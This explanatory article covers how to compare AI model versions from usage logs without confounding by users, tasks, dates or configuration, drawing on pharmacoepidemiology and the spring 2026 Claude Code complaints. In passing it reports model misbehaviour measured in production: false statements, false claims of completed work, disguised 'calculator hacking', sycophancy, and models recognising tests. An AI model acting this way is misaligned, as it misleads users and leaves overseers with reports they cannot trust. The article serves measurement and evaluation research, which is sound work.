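# Comparing AI model versions from usage logs: how to separate the effect of the model from who used it, for what and when

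## What do usage logs record, and why can a raw comparison of two versions mislead?

A usage log is a stored record of real conversations with an AI model, or of sessions in which a model works as an agent, running commands and editing files to carry out a task. Each named release of a model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2, is a model version. Companies release new versions every few months, and developers, business customers and ordinary users want to know whether the latest one behaves better or worse than the one before. An easy way to find out is to count how often each version did something unwanted in the logs and compare the rates.

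Nobody assigned the versions at random, so the people who used the new version may differ from those who used the old one. They may also have asked for different things, in a different month. The gap between the two rates may therefore reflect these differences as well as the effect of the model.

### One row of a log

An invented row from a chat log might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
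| Date and time | 14 March 2026, 09:12 |
| User | A code that stands for one account |
| Version | Version B |
| Context | "Should I quit my job?", with the conversation so far |
| Output | The model's answer |
| Feedback | Thumbs down |
| Label, added later | Sycophantic: yes |

*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) reduces a log row to a context, the model chosen, the output, an outcome and, sometimes, extra feedback. Real logs vary around that pattern. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a public collection of about a million conversations with chatbots that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The collection includes the time, the transcript, the model, the user's country and a scrambled network address. The scrambled address lets a researcher link one person's conversations without learning who the person is.

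Agent logs are much longer. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 635,886 sessions of coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A record can include the user, the event that started the session, the prompt, the agent's written reasoning, every command with its result, and a link to the resulting code change. The collection includes failed sessions. But the model's name is missing for 25.3% of sessions, so those sessions can't be used to compare versions.

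The raw record does not show whether an answer was bad. That label has to be added afterwards, usually by another AI model working from a written definition. The behaviours people want to compare include sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise), refusals, false claims, and tasks that an agent abandons or wrongly reports as finished. Some of these are common. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) found sycophancy in 9% of a sample of conversations where people sought personal guidance. Others are rare enough that analysts count them per 100,000 answers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in about 322 of every 100,000 production answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 presented as true something that its own reasoning had marked as untrue, and in 259 it claimed to have completed work that it had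 not done.

### Who holds the logs, and why anyone relies on them

The companies that run the models hold the largest and most recent logs. OpenAI says labs usually cannot share them with outside researchers because the conversations are private. Business customers can keep records of their own use. For example, Anthropic lets organisations export records from its agent product Cowork that show the model, cost and errors for each request, and whether a person approved each action. Everyone else depends on public collections, which are older or narrower.

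Benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) would avoid some of this problem, since every version gets the same tasks. But Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* that benchmark runs have no real developer in the loop, so they cannot show an agent drifting away from what a developer wanted over several rounds of requests. Models can also often tell a test from real use. When Williams and colleagues used a copy of GPT-5.2 to classify that model's transcripts, it labelled 98.9–100% of runs from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

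Logs can also capture behavior too rare to show up reliably in a benchmark. "Calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do sums while acting as though it had searched for something, appeared in about 35 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 answers. At that rate, a benchmark of 1,000 ordinary prompts would contain a third of a case on average, while a sample of 700,000 logged answers should contain about 250.

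Researchers can also use logs to investigate questions that arise only after the fact. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse, and Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD had called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce the problems. An experiment has to start before the weeks in question, so stored records may be the only evidence for checking a complaint about the past.

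### The comparison that no log contains

Suppose version A answered a conversation badly. To tell whether the version was the cause, we would need to know how version B would have handled the same request from the same person. This missing outcome is called the counterfactual. Logs don't contain it, because each row records only the answer of the version that was used and what followed. The same problem arises even in Anthropic's guidance study, which tested models on fixed conversations. The newer models were less sycophantic in that test, but many things change between model generations, and Anthropic says that without a counterfactual it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from its new training data.

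Randomisation gets around this for groups, though not for single conversations. If a coin toss decides which version each user gets, the two groups will on average have the same mix of tasks, skills and moods, including everything that nobody recorded. Each group then shows roughly what would have happened to the other if it had used the other version. In an A/B test, a company splits its users at random between two versions over the same weeks and compares the results. The website behind *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), another public collection, had one interface where users talked to two anonymous models picked at random and another where they picked the two models themselves. The choice of model is independent of the user's tastes only in the first interface.

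A/B tests are better evidence where they exist, but Jin and Syrgkanis argue that they stay small in practice because overriding people's choice of model is costly and disrupts their work. Most of the data therefore comes from ordinary use, which is subject to confounders, factors that affect both which version answers and the outcome. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a router, a program that sends each request to one of several models. If the router sends the hard requests to the larger model, that model may show more failures in the log only because its requests were harder. A user's taste can also be a confounder. Jin and Syrgkanis imagine a reader who likes short summaries, picks a model known for them, and then rates the result generously.

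An analyst can correct for a confounder that the log records, such as the type of task. Correcting for an unrecorded confounder is much harder, and more rows do not help, because they make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

Correction also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of user and task in the comparison had some chance of getting either version. If all the programmers moved to the new version on launch day, the log has no later coding sessions with the old version to compare with theirs. Tang and colleagues had a similar problem and did not compare models. One of their two sources did not record which model was used. In the other, *SWE-chat* (2026), a set of coding sessions recorded with developers' consent, Claude models gave 94.9% of the responses whose model was known.

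### A better version that looks worse

Suppose that a company's users do two things with its model: coding and asking for personal advice. Advice is the harder of the two to get right. The old version gives a bad answer to 1% of coding requests and 8% of advice requests. The new version improves on both, with 0.8% and 7%. Meanwhile the traffic has changed. Coding made up 80% of the old version's requests but makes up only half of the new version's. For 10,000 requests to each version, the counts are:

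| | Old: requests | Old: bad answers | New: requests | New: bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8,000 | 80 (1%) | 5,000 | 40 (0.8%) |
| Advice | 2,000 | 160 (8%) | 5,000 | 350 (7%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 240 (2.4%) | 10,000 | 390 (3.9%) |

The raw rate of bad answers has gone up by more than half, although the new version is better at everything people ask of it. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. There is no trick in the arithmetic. A total rate is an average of the rates for each task, weighted by how much of each task the version received:

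- old version: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 8% = 2.4%
- new version: 0.5 × 0.8% + 0.5 × 7% = 3.9%

Users determine the weights. Their shift towards advice adds more bad answers than the better model removes, so the better model has a higher overall rate of bad answers. This reversal disappears when both overall rates are calculated with the same weights, a correction called standardisation.

The error can just as easily make a new version look better than it is. Suppose the old version, with rates of 1% for coding and 8% for advice, is used equally for both, so its total rate is 4.5%. If the new version is worse on both, at 1.2% and 9%, but 80% of its use is coding, its total rate is only about 2.8%.

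In real data, rates differ enough between tasks that a change in the mix of tasks can noticeably shift the overall rate. In Anthropic's guidance study, sycophancy appeared in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, compared with 9% overall. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the sample. If that share doubled and the other topics shrank in proportion, the overall rate would rise from 9% to about 11% even if the model stayed the same.

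Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. In production, the rate of disallowed sexual content rose from 53.0 per 100,000 answers with GPT-5.1 to 88.7 with GPT-5.2. But when Williams and colleagues ran both versions on stored GPT-5.1 conversations, a method called replay, the rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8. Perhaps users were asking for different things by the time GPT-5.2 was in use. The raw rise is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.2 was worse, though the case doesn't show that it was better, because the replay may not have matched production conditions closely enough.

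### Why borrow from drug safety?

Drug safety researchers have faced this problem for decades. They want to know whether a new drug does more harm in ordinary patients than an established one, and their data are insurance claims and medical records that insurers and hospitals created for other purposes. Doctors chose the treatments, and a doctor may well keep the new drug for sicker patients, much as a user may keep the new model for harder tasks.

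Pharmacoepidemiology has also learned from a well-known failure, described in *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* (Her, Rouette and colleagues, 2024). Several observational studies suggested that hormone therapy protected women's hearts after the menopause. A large randomised trial, the Women's Health Initiative, then found more cardiovascular events among the women who started it. One common explanation is that the observational studies compared users with non-users in a way that no sensible experiment would. Many of the field's current methods are rules for choosing whom to compare and when to start counting, and those rules can also be applied to software. The analogy is limited because researchers can send a stored prompt to a second model but can't have a patient repeat the same year on another drug.

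### Four sources of distortion

Four things can distort a comparison of versions from logs: choice, date, adaptation and measurement.

The problem in the router example is how versions are chosen. Users, companies or software pick a version for reasons that also affect the result. Drug researchers call this confounding by indication when a patient's illness is the reason for choosing a treatment.

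Date matters because a new version usually replaces an old one, so their records come from different weeks. Williams and colleagues took their GPT-5.1 conversations from 12 November to 9 December 2025 and their GPT-5.2 conversations from 11 December to 31 January. The typical behaviour's rate changed more within the life of a single version than from one version to the next, though changes to OpenAI's standing instructions to the model may explain part of this. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* likewise traces the complaints about Claude Code to three product changes in March and April 2026, including a lower default for how long the model reasons and a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning. Each change affected different users on different dates, and together they looked like one broad decline.

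Adaptation is how users change their behavior in response to the model. People who find that a new version works well may give it harder tasks, so its failure rate can stay flat even as its ability improves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this a major concern for forecasts based on old conversations. Tasks do seem to change over time. Anthropic estimates that the value of the typical task rose by about 25% in a set of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Better models could have caused that rise, but so could a change in who was using the product.

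Changes in how usage is measured can look like differences between models. Zhao and colleagues ran two automatic detectors of toxic language over the same user messages. One flagged 8.12% of them and the other 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. Anyone who switched detectors between versions would find a difference that had nothing to do with the models. What counts as a session can also change. For two weeks in late 2025, requests for code review made up 35,080 of the 54,299 sessions that Richards and colleagues collected from GitHub, but they were rare outside those weeks. GitHub probably filed them as agent sessions for a short time, so any version used heavily in those weeks has thousands of code review sessions that other versions mostly lack.

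## What counts as a model version, and which effect is the comparison meant to estimate?

Before removing these distortions, an analyst has to choose the estimand, which is the exact quantity the study sets out to estimate. The question "Does version B abandon coding tasks more often than version A?" doesn't specify whose tasks to count, over what period, at which settings, or how to treat a user who tries version B for a day and goes back to version A. Each choice leads to a different number, and the same logs may be good enough for one estimand and useless for another.

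### Writing down the experiment first

Epidemiologists define the effect they want to estimate by describing the randomised experiment they would run if they could, which they call the target trial. Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, divide its protocol into seven parts and fill them in for a trial of hormone therapy and breast cancer. The table shows their example beside an invented trial of a coding agent.

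| Part of the protocol | Hormone therapy | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Women within five years of menopause in 2005–2010, with no history of cancer and no hormone therapy in the past two years | Accounts that ran the agent in each of the past four weeks and have never used version B |
| Treatment strategies | Take no hormone therapy, or start oestrogen plus progestin and continue unless one of four illnesses occurs | Use version A or version B for four weeks, both at high reasoning effort, with the same system prompt, tools and software release |
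| Assignment | At random; each woman knows her group | At random by account; each user can see the version |
| Follow-up | From assignment until diagnosis, death, loss of contact or five years | From assignment until the account closes or four weeks pass |
| Outcome | Breast cancer that an oncologist diagnoses within five years | Share of coding tasks in which the agent stops early without the user telling it to |
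| Contrast | Effect of assignment, and effect of following the assigned strategy | The same two effects |
| Analysis | Compare risks between groups; for the effect of following the strategy, also adjust for whatever predicts dropping it | Compare abandonment rates between groups, with the same adjustment for whatever predicts switching version |

In *The Target Trial Framework for Causal Inference From Observational Data*, Hernán, Dahabreh and colleagues (2025) divide the work into two steps, specifying the trial and then imitating it with existing data. The imitation never supplies the randomisation. But Baumeister, Leiva-Escobar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* that people who work with observational data worry so much about randomisation that they neglect a trial's other strength, its precise question.

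Several rows of the table are harder to imitate with logs than they look. Eligibility, for example, can depend only on what was already true at the start. Keeping only accounts that stayed active for the full four weeks would give complete records, but it would leave out people who left during that time because of a bad version. During the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026, Fortune reported that several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Hernán and Robins would count such users as eligible, treat them as lost during the study, and adjust for the loss.

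The analyst assigns each account to the group for the version it started using, then adjusts for the confounders that the log records.

Time zero is the moment when eligibility, assignment and follow-up all begin. For someone who moves to version B, it is the first use of B. Someone who stays on A has no such event, because they could have moved on any day and didn't. Hernán and Robins accept two solutions. The analyst can pick one eligible date for each person, either the earliest or a random one. Or the analyst can start a new small trial at regular intervals, say every week, let the same account enter several of them, and correct the margin of error for the repeated appearances.

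Users also take time to update their software. A trial can allow for this with a grace period, such as a week in which a user assigned to version B may still be on A. During that week, the records of someone still on A fit both groups. Hernán and Robins suggest entering two copies of such a person, one in each group, and removing a copy when the person's behaviour no longer fits its group. A task abandoned before either copy is removed counts against both versions. The removals can bias the result, so the analysis must adjust for them. This method also can't estimate the effect of assignment, because both groups start with the same people.

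The outcome also needs checking, because the same record can mean different things. In insurance data, a diagnosis code for breast cancer may only mean that a doctor suspected cancer and ordered a test. Similarly, a coding session that ends with no change to the code might be an abandoned task, or the user might only have asked a question. The unit of counting also affects the result, because a rate per task gives the most weight to the heaviest users. The engineer whose logs appear later in this section had 6,852 session files from about two months, about as many as 685 people with ten sessions each, but a rate per user would count him only once.

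### The version people get and the version they use

In most trials, some participants stop following their assigned strategy. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference between the groups as assigned, whatever participants did afterwards. The per-protocol effect is the difference that would have occurred if everyone had followed their assigned strategy.

A default setting in software works much like an assignment. In early March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which sets how long the model reasons, from high to medium. The change applied to Max and Team subscribers, who could change it back, according to NewReleases' copy of the release note, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*. Anthropic later wrote that most users kept the medium default, even after it added notices about the setting.

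Suppose, with invented numbers, that medium effort makes the agent abandon 2 more tasks in every 100 for every user. A fifth of users have hard tasks, notice the change and switch back to high effort. All users run the same number of tasks.

| | Share of users | Tasks abandoned at high effort | Tasks abandoned at medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the new default | 80% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Go back to high | 20% | 10% | 12% |
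| Everyone | 100% | 4% | 6% |

Before the change, everyone uses high effort and the abandonment rate is 4%. Afterwards, 80% of tasks run at medium effort, with a rate of 4.5%, and 20% run at high effort, with a rate of 10%, so the overall rate is 0.8 × 4.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 5.6%. The new default therefore raises the rate by 1.6 points, and actually using medium effort raises it by 2 points (1.6 / 0.8). Someone who ignores the default and compares the later logs by effort level may well conclude that less reasoning helps, because the rate is lower at medium effort than at high.

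A company choosing a default needs the 1.6, because some customers will always override the default. A customer choosing a setting needs the 2. Estimating both requires a log that records each user's default and the setting used for each request. Hernán and Robins draw a similar distinction for medical databases, where records of prescriptions come closer to assignment than records of which drugs the pharmacy dispensed.

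Sometimes the company makes the choice for the user. The same release removed two older models, Opus 4 and 4.1, from Claude Code on Anthropic's own service, and automatically moved everyone who had pinned either one in their settings to Opus 4.6. These users did not choose when to switch, which removes one source of bias. But they were still an unusual group because they had deliberately kept an old model, and nobody on that service remained on the old models to compare them with.

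A single session can also contain more than one model. InfoQ (2026) reports complaints on Reddit that Claude Code hands some work to sub-agents running on Haiku, a cheaper model. If an analyst labels each session by the model the user selected, the comparison is between users' selections, and Haiku's mistakes count against Opus in sessions where the user selected Opus. To learn about Opus itself, the analyst would have to check which model handled each request.

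### One name, several configurations

Both effects assume that "version B" means one thing. Write Y(B) for what would happen in a session if version B handled it. The consistency condition is that when B did handle the session, the outcome in the log is Y(B):

if V = B, then Y = Y(B)

If the name "version B" covers several configurations that behave differently, Y(B), the outcome under version B, has no single value, so the comparison has no well-defined effect to estimate.

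With drugs, the usual problem is the dose. Baumeister and colleagues advise that a protocol should fix the drug, dose and frequency, but their own worked example, on whether thiazides (a type of blood pressure medicine) cause tooth decay, allows any dose. The result is an average over the doses that doctors prescribed. That average may be useful, but it could change if doctors prescribed higher doses.

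A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same under a given version name, but much of the software around them changes. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists 17 releases of Claude Code between 1 and 18 April 2026. Most of the entries concern things like crashes and menus, but some could affect a comparison. One release changed how much existing text the agent's editing tool quotes when it replaces something. Another fixed a fault that had kept messages out of the stored transcript if the user typed them while Claude was working, so a count of users' corrections could rise after that date even if users corrected Claude no more often. Release notes from Anthropic (2026) late in the year mention new built-in design guidance that treats two typefaces, Inter and Space Grotesk, as good defaults, which could affect a comparison of the fonts that two models choose.

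The effect of a mixture of configurations can be written out. Let r(v, c) be the abandonment rate of version v in configuration c, and let s(v, c) be the share of that version's tasks that ran in that configuration. If the tasks are otherwise alike, the difference between the two logged rates is the sum of two parts:

- part due to the weights: Σ s(A, c) × [r(B, c) − r(A, c)]
- part due to the configuration: Σ [s(B, c) − s(A, c)] × r(B, c)

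Suppose version A abandons 4% of tasks at high effort and 6% at medium, and version B abandons 3% and 5%. If 90% of A's tasks ran at high effort but only 10% of B's did, the logged abandonment rates are 4.2% for A and 4.8% for B. B's new weights lowered the rate by 1 point, and the change in settings raised it by 1.6 points.

Whether the configuration part is an error depends on the question. A safety researcher who wants to know what a new round of training did should hold the configuration fixed. A customer who will accept whatever settings come with the new version wants the total effect. As of April 2026, Claude Code ran Opus 4.7 by default at "xhigh" effort, a level above high. According to Anthropic's *Week 22 · May 25–29, 2026* (2026), its successor Opus 4.8 defaults to high. Someone who switched from 4.7 to 4.8 and kept the default settings got new weights and a lower effort setting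 on the same day.

Holding the configuration fixed is not always possible. When Anthropic introduced the xhigh effort level for Opus 4.7, other models fell back to high if a user selected it, so the logs from that time can't contain Opus 4.6 at xhigh. Anthropic also calibrates the effort levels for each model, so "high" may not mean the same amount of reasoning in two of them. And it tunes the surrounding software for each new model before release, so a comparison under identical software may run one version in software tuned for the other.

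An analyst needs to hold fixed only the details that affect the outcome. Repairing a menu crash, for example, probably doesn't affect whether the agent finishes its work. But even the people who make the software can misjudge which details matter. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It had found no harm in several weeks of internal testing. After users complained, it ran a broader set of tests, and on one of them scores fell by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

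Hernán and Robins consider an estimate well defined if someone can describe the trial it corresponds to. A comparison of Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6, each at its default effort, for Team subscribers in the last week of April meets that standard, but the common question "Did Claude get worse this spring?" does not.

### The Claude Code complaints, February to April 2026

On 2 April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, the AMD executive who found Claude Code unusable for complex engineering, filed issue 42796 in its public GitHub repository. In the issue's title, quoted in *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (VibeCodeHQ, 2026), she blamed "the Feb updates". The full analysis is in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Ben Vanik, whose GitHub name is benvanik, had Claude write it. The logs, from four projects, appear to be his alone.

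It covers 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April. They contain 234,760 tool calls (single actions such as reading or editing a file) and 17,871 thinking blocks, the stretches of reasoning that the model writes before it acts. Vanik's measures moved in the same direction:

| | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
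| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

LeadDev summarises the complaint as a move away from a "research-first" approach, in which the agent read widely before changing anything. The analysis attributes this move to a cut in the model's reasoning, and links the cut to an update that removed the reasoning text from the logs. The text began to disappear on 5 March, was missing from 58% of blocks on 8 March, and was missing from all blocks from 12 March.

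One of the most striking numbers, the count of times Vanik's hook fired, is also one of the weakest. The hook was a small script that ran whenever the agent tried to stop. It searched the agent's last message for phrases such as "good stopping point" or "should I continue", and if it found one, it made the agent carry on. It fired 173 times between 8 and 25 March and, by Vanik's account, never before. But he doesn't say when he created it, and he writes that it was unnecessary in the good period and that he added each phrase after a specific incident. So the hook seems not to have existed for some or all of the time before 8 March, in which case the earlier zero doesn't show that the phrases were absent. Searching the old transcripts for them would have given a real baseline. The listed categories add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176, and neither matches the total of 173. The hook also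 changed the configuration, because it forced the agent to continue.

### Did the model reason less, or did the logs stop showing it?

Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on the issue and, as bcherny, on the forum Hacker News. He said that the March update only hid the reasoning from the screen and from locally stored transcripts, and did not shorten it. Someone analyzing local files could easily take the missing text as a sign that the model was reasoning less.

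Vanik had anticipated part of this. He estimated the length of the hidden reasoning from each thinking block's "signature" field, which stays in the log when the text is removed. In 7,146 blocks that had both a signature and visible text, the correlation between their lengths was 0.971 (1 would be perfect). All the blocks with visible text date from before 12 March, so the estimates for later weeks assume that the relationship still held.

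If it did, the estimates count against Vanik's headline claim. The typical block fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. After the text had disappeared completely, the estimate was about 600. The reasoning in his sessions seems to have become shorter, but that happened weeks before the update he blamed, and it did not shorten further when the update arrived.

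Cherny offered two other causes for the February decline. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code switched to "adaptive thinking", which lets the model adjust how long it reasons. Medium effort became the default in early March, too late to explain a fall in February. Vanik replied that he had been running at maximum effort with adaptive thinking turned off, but he did not say since when. If he used those settings throughout, neither change should have affected him.

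### Anthropic's explanation and its fit to the logs

Anthropic published its postmortem on 23 April, about seven weeks after the first of the three product changes it blamed. The table lists these changes after adaptive thinking, which the postmortem does not include.

| Change | Dates | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive thinking by default | From 9 February | Opus 4.6, unless the user opted out |
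| Medium effort by default | 4 March to 7 April | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, unless the user chose another level |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, after a session had sat idle for over an hour |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 |

The bug came from an attempt to save money and time. When someone resumed a session after an hour, the software was supposed to clear out old reasoning once. Instead it did so at every later turn, so the agent gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. How much this hurt depended on how a person worked. Someone who finishes each task in one sitting would never have encountered the bug, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) often leaves sessions for an hour or a day, and had 11 of them open when he read the postmortem.

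A Team subscriber who kept every default and often resumed old sessions could have used Opus 4.6 in five configurations between 9 February and 20 April: high effort, medium effort, medium with the bug, high with the bug, and high with the length limits. The log would show the same model name throughout. The dates also depend on the plan. The postmortem puts the return to high effort on 7 April, but that day's changelog entry lists Team, Enterprise and several kinds of business access, and does not mention Max or Pro subscribers.

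Anthropic had the same difficulty in its own checks. Some of its staff were not using the public build, and an unrelated change in how the software displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even tests of the public build missed it.

The postmortem is good evidence that Claude Code had faults, each with a date, a mechanism and a fix, but they explain little of what is in Vanik's logs. His agent read 21.8 files per edit in the week of 26 January, based on only three days of data. The ratio fell to 6.3 the next week, then to 5.2, and was 2.8 by the week of 16 February. The earliest of the three changes came more than two weeks after that. The bug overlaps with only the last seven days of his data, and the length limits came after his data ended.

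Some users doubted that the surrounding software was to blame. In the Hacker News discussion, one person who ran Claude through a different coding tool reported the same decline and said that little in that tool had changed. Anthropic maintains that direct access to its models was unaffected. One person's impression is weak evidence against that claim, but comparing the same model across different software is a sensible way to test it.

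### What else changed in February

The weights may have changed. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so the earliest sessions in Vanik's "good" period must have used an older model. He does not separate his counts by model, so the steepest part of the decline could be partly due to the difference between two versions. Readers cannot check this from his tables.

Vanik's work changed as well. He describes running one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project in February, and five to ten or more across ten projects in early March. His percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the two good weeks and about 14,900 in the 16 days from 8 March. An agent starting a new project has fewer existing files to read before it writes. The share of file changes in which the agent wrote out a whole file rose from 4.9% to 10.0%. Vanik takes this as a sign of carelessness, but the new projects could also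 have raised the share, because they need new files. He also delegated more after a good month, which is a case of a user adapting to the model.

The size of the change in workload is hard to determine. Vanik reports an 80-fold rise in requests to the model, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. But he also counts 5,608 of his own prompts in February, and every prompt needs at least one request, so the February figure must be missing a large part of the traffic.

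Vanik's comparison shows that his sessions changed. In his logs, the agent edited more files without reading them and he stopped it more often, and the differences are far too large to be chance. But the comparison can't show why, because new weights, adaptive thinking, lower effort and a different workload all arrived within about five weeks, and he has no group of similar sessions that had one of these changes without the others.

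Anthropic could sometimes check a single explanation because it had records that users lacked. Another user sent in five transcripts of poor sessions. Cherny replied that every request had gone out at high effort, which ruled out the medium default as the cause. The model had written no reasoning in the turns where it made things up, and the turns with long reasoning were correct. He suspected adaptive thinking and suggested turning it off. The user did so and reported similar failures, while someone else who tried it reported a huge improvement. Neither described running the same task with adaptive thinking on and off.

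## Why do different versions attract different tasks and users?

A person or a piece of software chose the version that answered in each row of a log, often for a reason that also affects how the session turns out. For example, a developer may switch to a new version because the old one has just failed.

### Confounding by indication

Doctors call the reason for a treatment its indication. Confounding by indication occurs when the indication, or something associated with it, causes an outcome that appears to come from the treatment. The Catalog of Bias entry *Confounding by indication* describes an observational study that found more asthma among children who had taken paracetamol when they were younger. But parents give paracetamol for fevers and infections, which may themselves be associated with a higher risk of later asthma. Paracetamol could therefore look harmful even if it had no effect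 on asthma.

Knowing that people had reasons for choosing a treatment is not enough to tell whether a raw comparison overstates or understates its benefit. A flu vaccine looks less effective than it is if the people who get it are sicker than average, and more effective if they are healthier. A review described in Catalog of Bias found some confounding by indication in 17 of 23 flu vaccine studies. In the twelve studies that reported deaths from any cause and adjusted for confounders, the adjustment raised the vaccine's estimated benefit by 12%.

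### The first patients of a new drug

New drugs are especially prone to this problem. In *Channeling bias in the interpretation of drug effects*, Petri and Urquhart (1991) call it channelling when doctors prescribe similar drugs to patients with different prognoses. When a company advertises a new drug's advantages, doctors give it to the patients who seem to need those advantages most. The particular illnesses those patients already had can then be mistaken for side effects.

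Coxibs are a well-studied case. These painkillers were introduced around 1999 as a gentler alternative to older anti-inflammatory drugs, which can cause stomach bleeding. *Prescription channeling of COX-2 inhibitors and traditional nonselective nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Moride, Ducruet and colleagues, 2005) examined who received them in Quebec in 2000, soon after the public drug plan began to pay for them. The odds of getting a coxib rather than an older drug were about four times as high for people aged 75 or over as for people under 55. They were also 57% higher for people who had previously used stomach-protecting medicine. Older age and earlier use of such medicine are both signs of a higher risk of bleeding, whichever painkiller the patient takes.

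Some of these patients had probably done badly on an older drug. People who had recently tried one for the first time had about twice the odds of getting a coxib. But 64% of patients on celecoxib and 73% of those on rofecoxib (the two coxibs studied) had filled no prescription for any anti-inflammatory painkiller in the previous year, so failure of an older drug can't be the whole explanation. The database also didn't record why people had stopped taking the older drugs.

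*Application of a propensity score to adjust for channelling bias with NSAIDs* (2004) compared bleeding in patients on newer and older painkillers. The patients on the newer drugs were older and more often had a history of stomach trouble. This channelling made the newer drugs look worse than they were. Adjusting for such differences lowered the estimated risk of bleeding on coxibs to 0.36 times the risk on older drugs. The margin of error is wide (0.14 to 0.97) because few patients in the data took coxibs.

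Similarly, a new model version can be given the tasks that the old one failed. Suppose a developer starts 100 tasks with the old version, which fails on 10 of them. She gives those 10 to the new version, which completes 6. The log shows a failure rate of 10% for the old version and 40% for the new one, although the new version completed six tasks that the old one had failed. The log has no data on how the new version would have done on the other 90 tasks.

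Petri and Urquhart point out that where doctors move patients step by step from one treatment to the next, a patient's drug history can reveal who has reached a new drug because of severe disease. An account's history can similarly show that a new version is getting harder work, if many of its sessions follow a failed session with the old version on the same code. This check misses users who first tried the task in another company's product, because those attempts are in that company's logs.

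News can also change who gets a treatment. *Propensity Score Estimation to Address Calendar Time-Specific Channeling in Comparative Effectiveness Research* describes how doctors may respond to an official safety warning by steering high-risk patients from one drug to another. A widely shared complaint about a model version could similarly drive away people with demanding work. If it does, the remaining tasks will be easier and the version's failure rate will fall.

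### When users choose the model

The best published evidence on how people choose between models comes from the March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026), a series of reports on how people use Claude. The data cover 5–12 February 2026. Opus is the most capable and most expensive of Anthropic's three classes of model, which also include Sonnet and Haiku. In paid accounts on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, Opus handled 51% of all use, 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational tasks.

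People also use Opus more for tasks from higher-paid occupations. Anthropic matched each task to an occupation and looked up the hourly wage. For every extra $10 an hour, the share of conversations using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and by 2.8 points on the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. Anthropic suggests that the increase is larger on the API because people who run automated workflows have more reason to switch between models.

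Differences like these can give two equally good models different failure rates. On Claude.ai, 34% of software developers' tasks involved Opus, compared with 12% of tutors' tasks. If a log contained equal numbers of developers' and tutors' tasks, and every model failed on 10% of the developers' tasks and 5% of the tutors', about 74% of the Opus tasks would come from developers, compared with 43% of the other models' tasks. Opus would then have a failure rate of 8.7% and the other models 7.1%.

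The log records the tasks, so an analyst can correct for the part of the gap between versions that comes from different tasks. But tasks with the same label can differ greatly in difficulty. A programmer may use Sonnet for routine changes and save Opus for a bug that two colleagues couldn't fix, and a classifier would label both as software development. The Economic Index measures the typical wage for a kind of work, which is a poor guide to how hard a particular request was.

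Anthropic offers several possible reasons for the pattern, and they don't all bias a comparison in the same way. People may save Opus for difficult tasks to avoid hitting their usage limits, which would make Opus look worse than it is. Or technical users may have noticed that Opus does better on their work and switched from Sonnet, the default. Comparing the two models on the tasks people give to Opus would then show a larger advantage for Opus than it has on ordinary tasks. In both cases, the log would show that the user selected Opus, but not why.

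These figures compare classes of model that were sold at the same time. They are weaker evidence about how people choose between an old version and its successor, where habit and curiosity may matter more than cost.

People also choose a product, and the product affects which model they get. In its June edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that Opus served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork. (The 10% can't be compared with the 51% in March, which covered only paid accounts.) The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so contained one human prompt. Counting users' follow-up messages as a sign of trouble could therefore make Opus appear to need less correction than Sonnet, when the difference came from the product.

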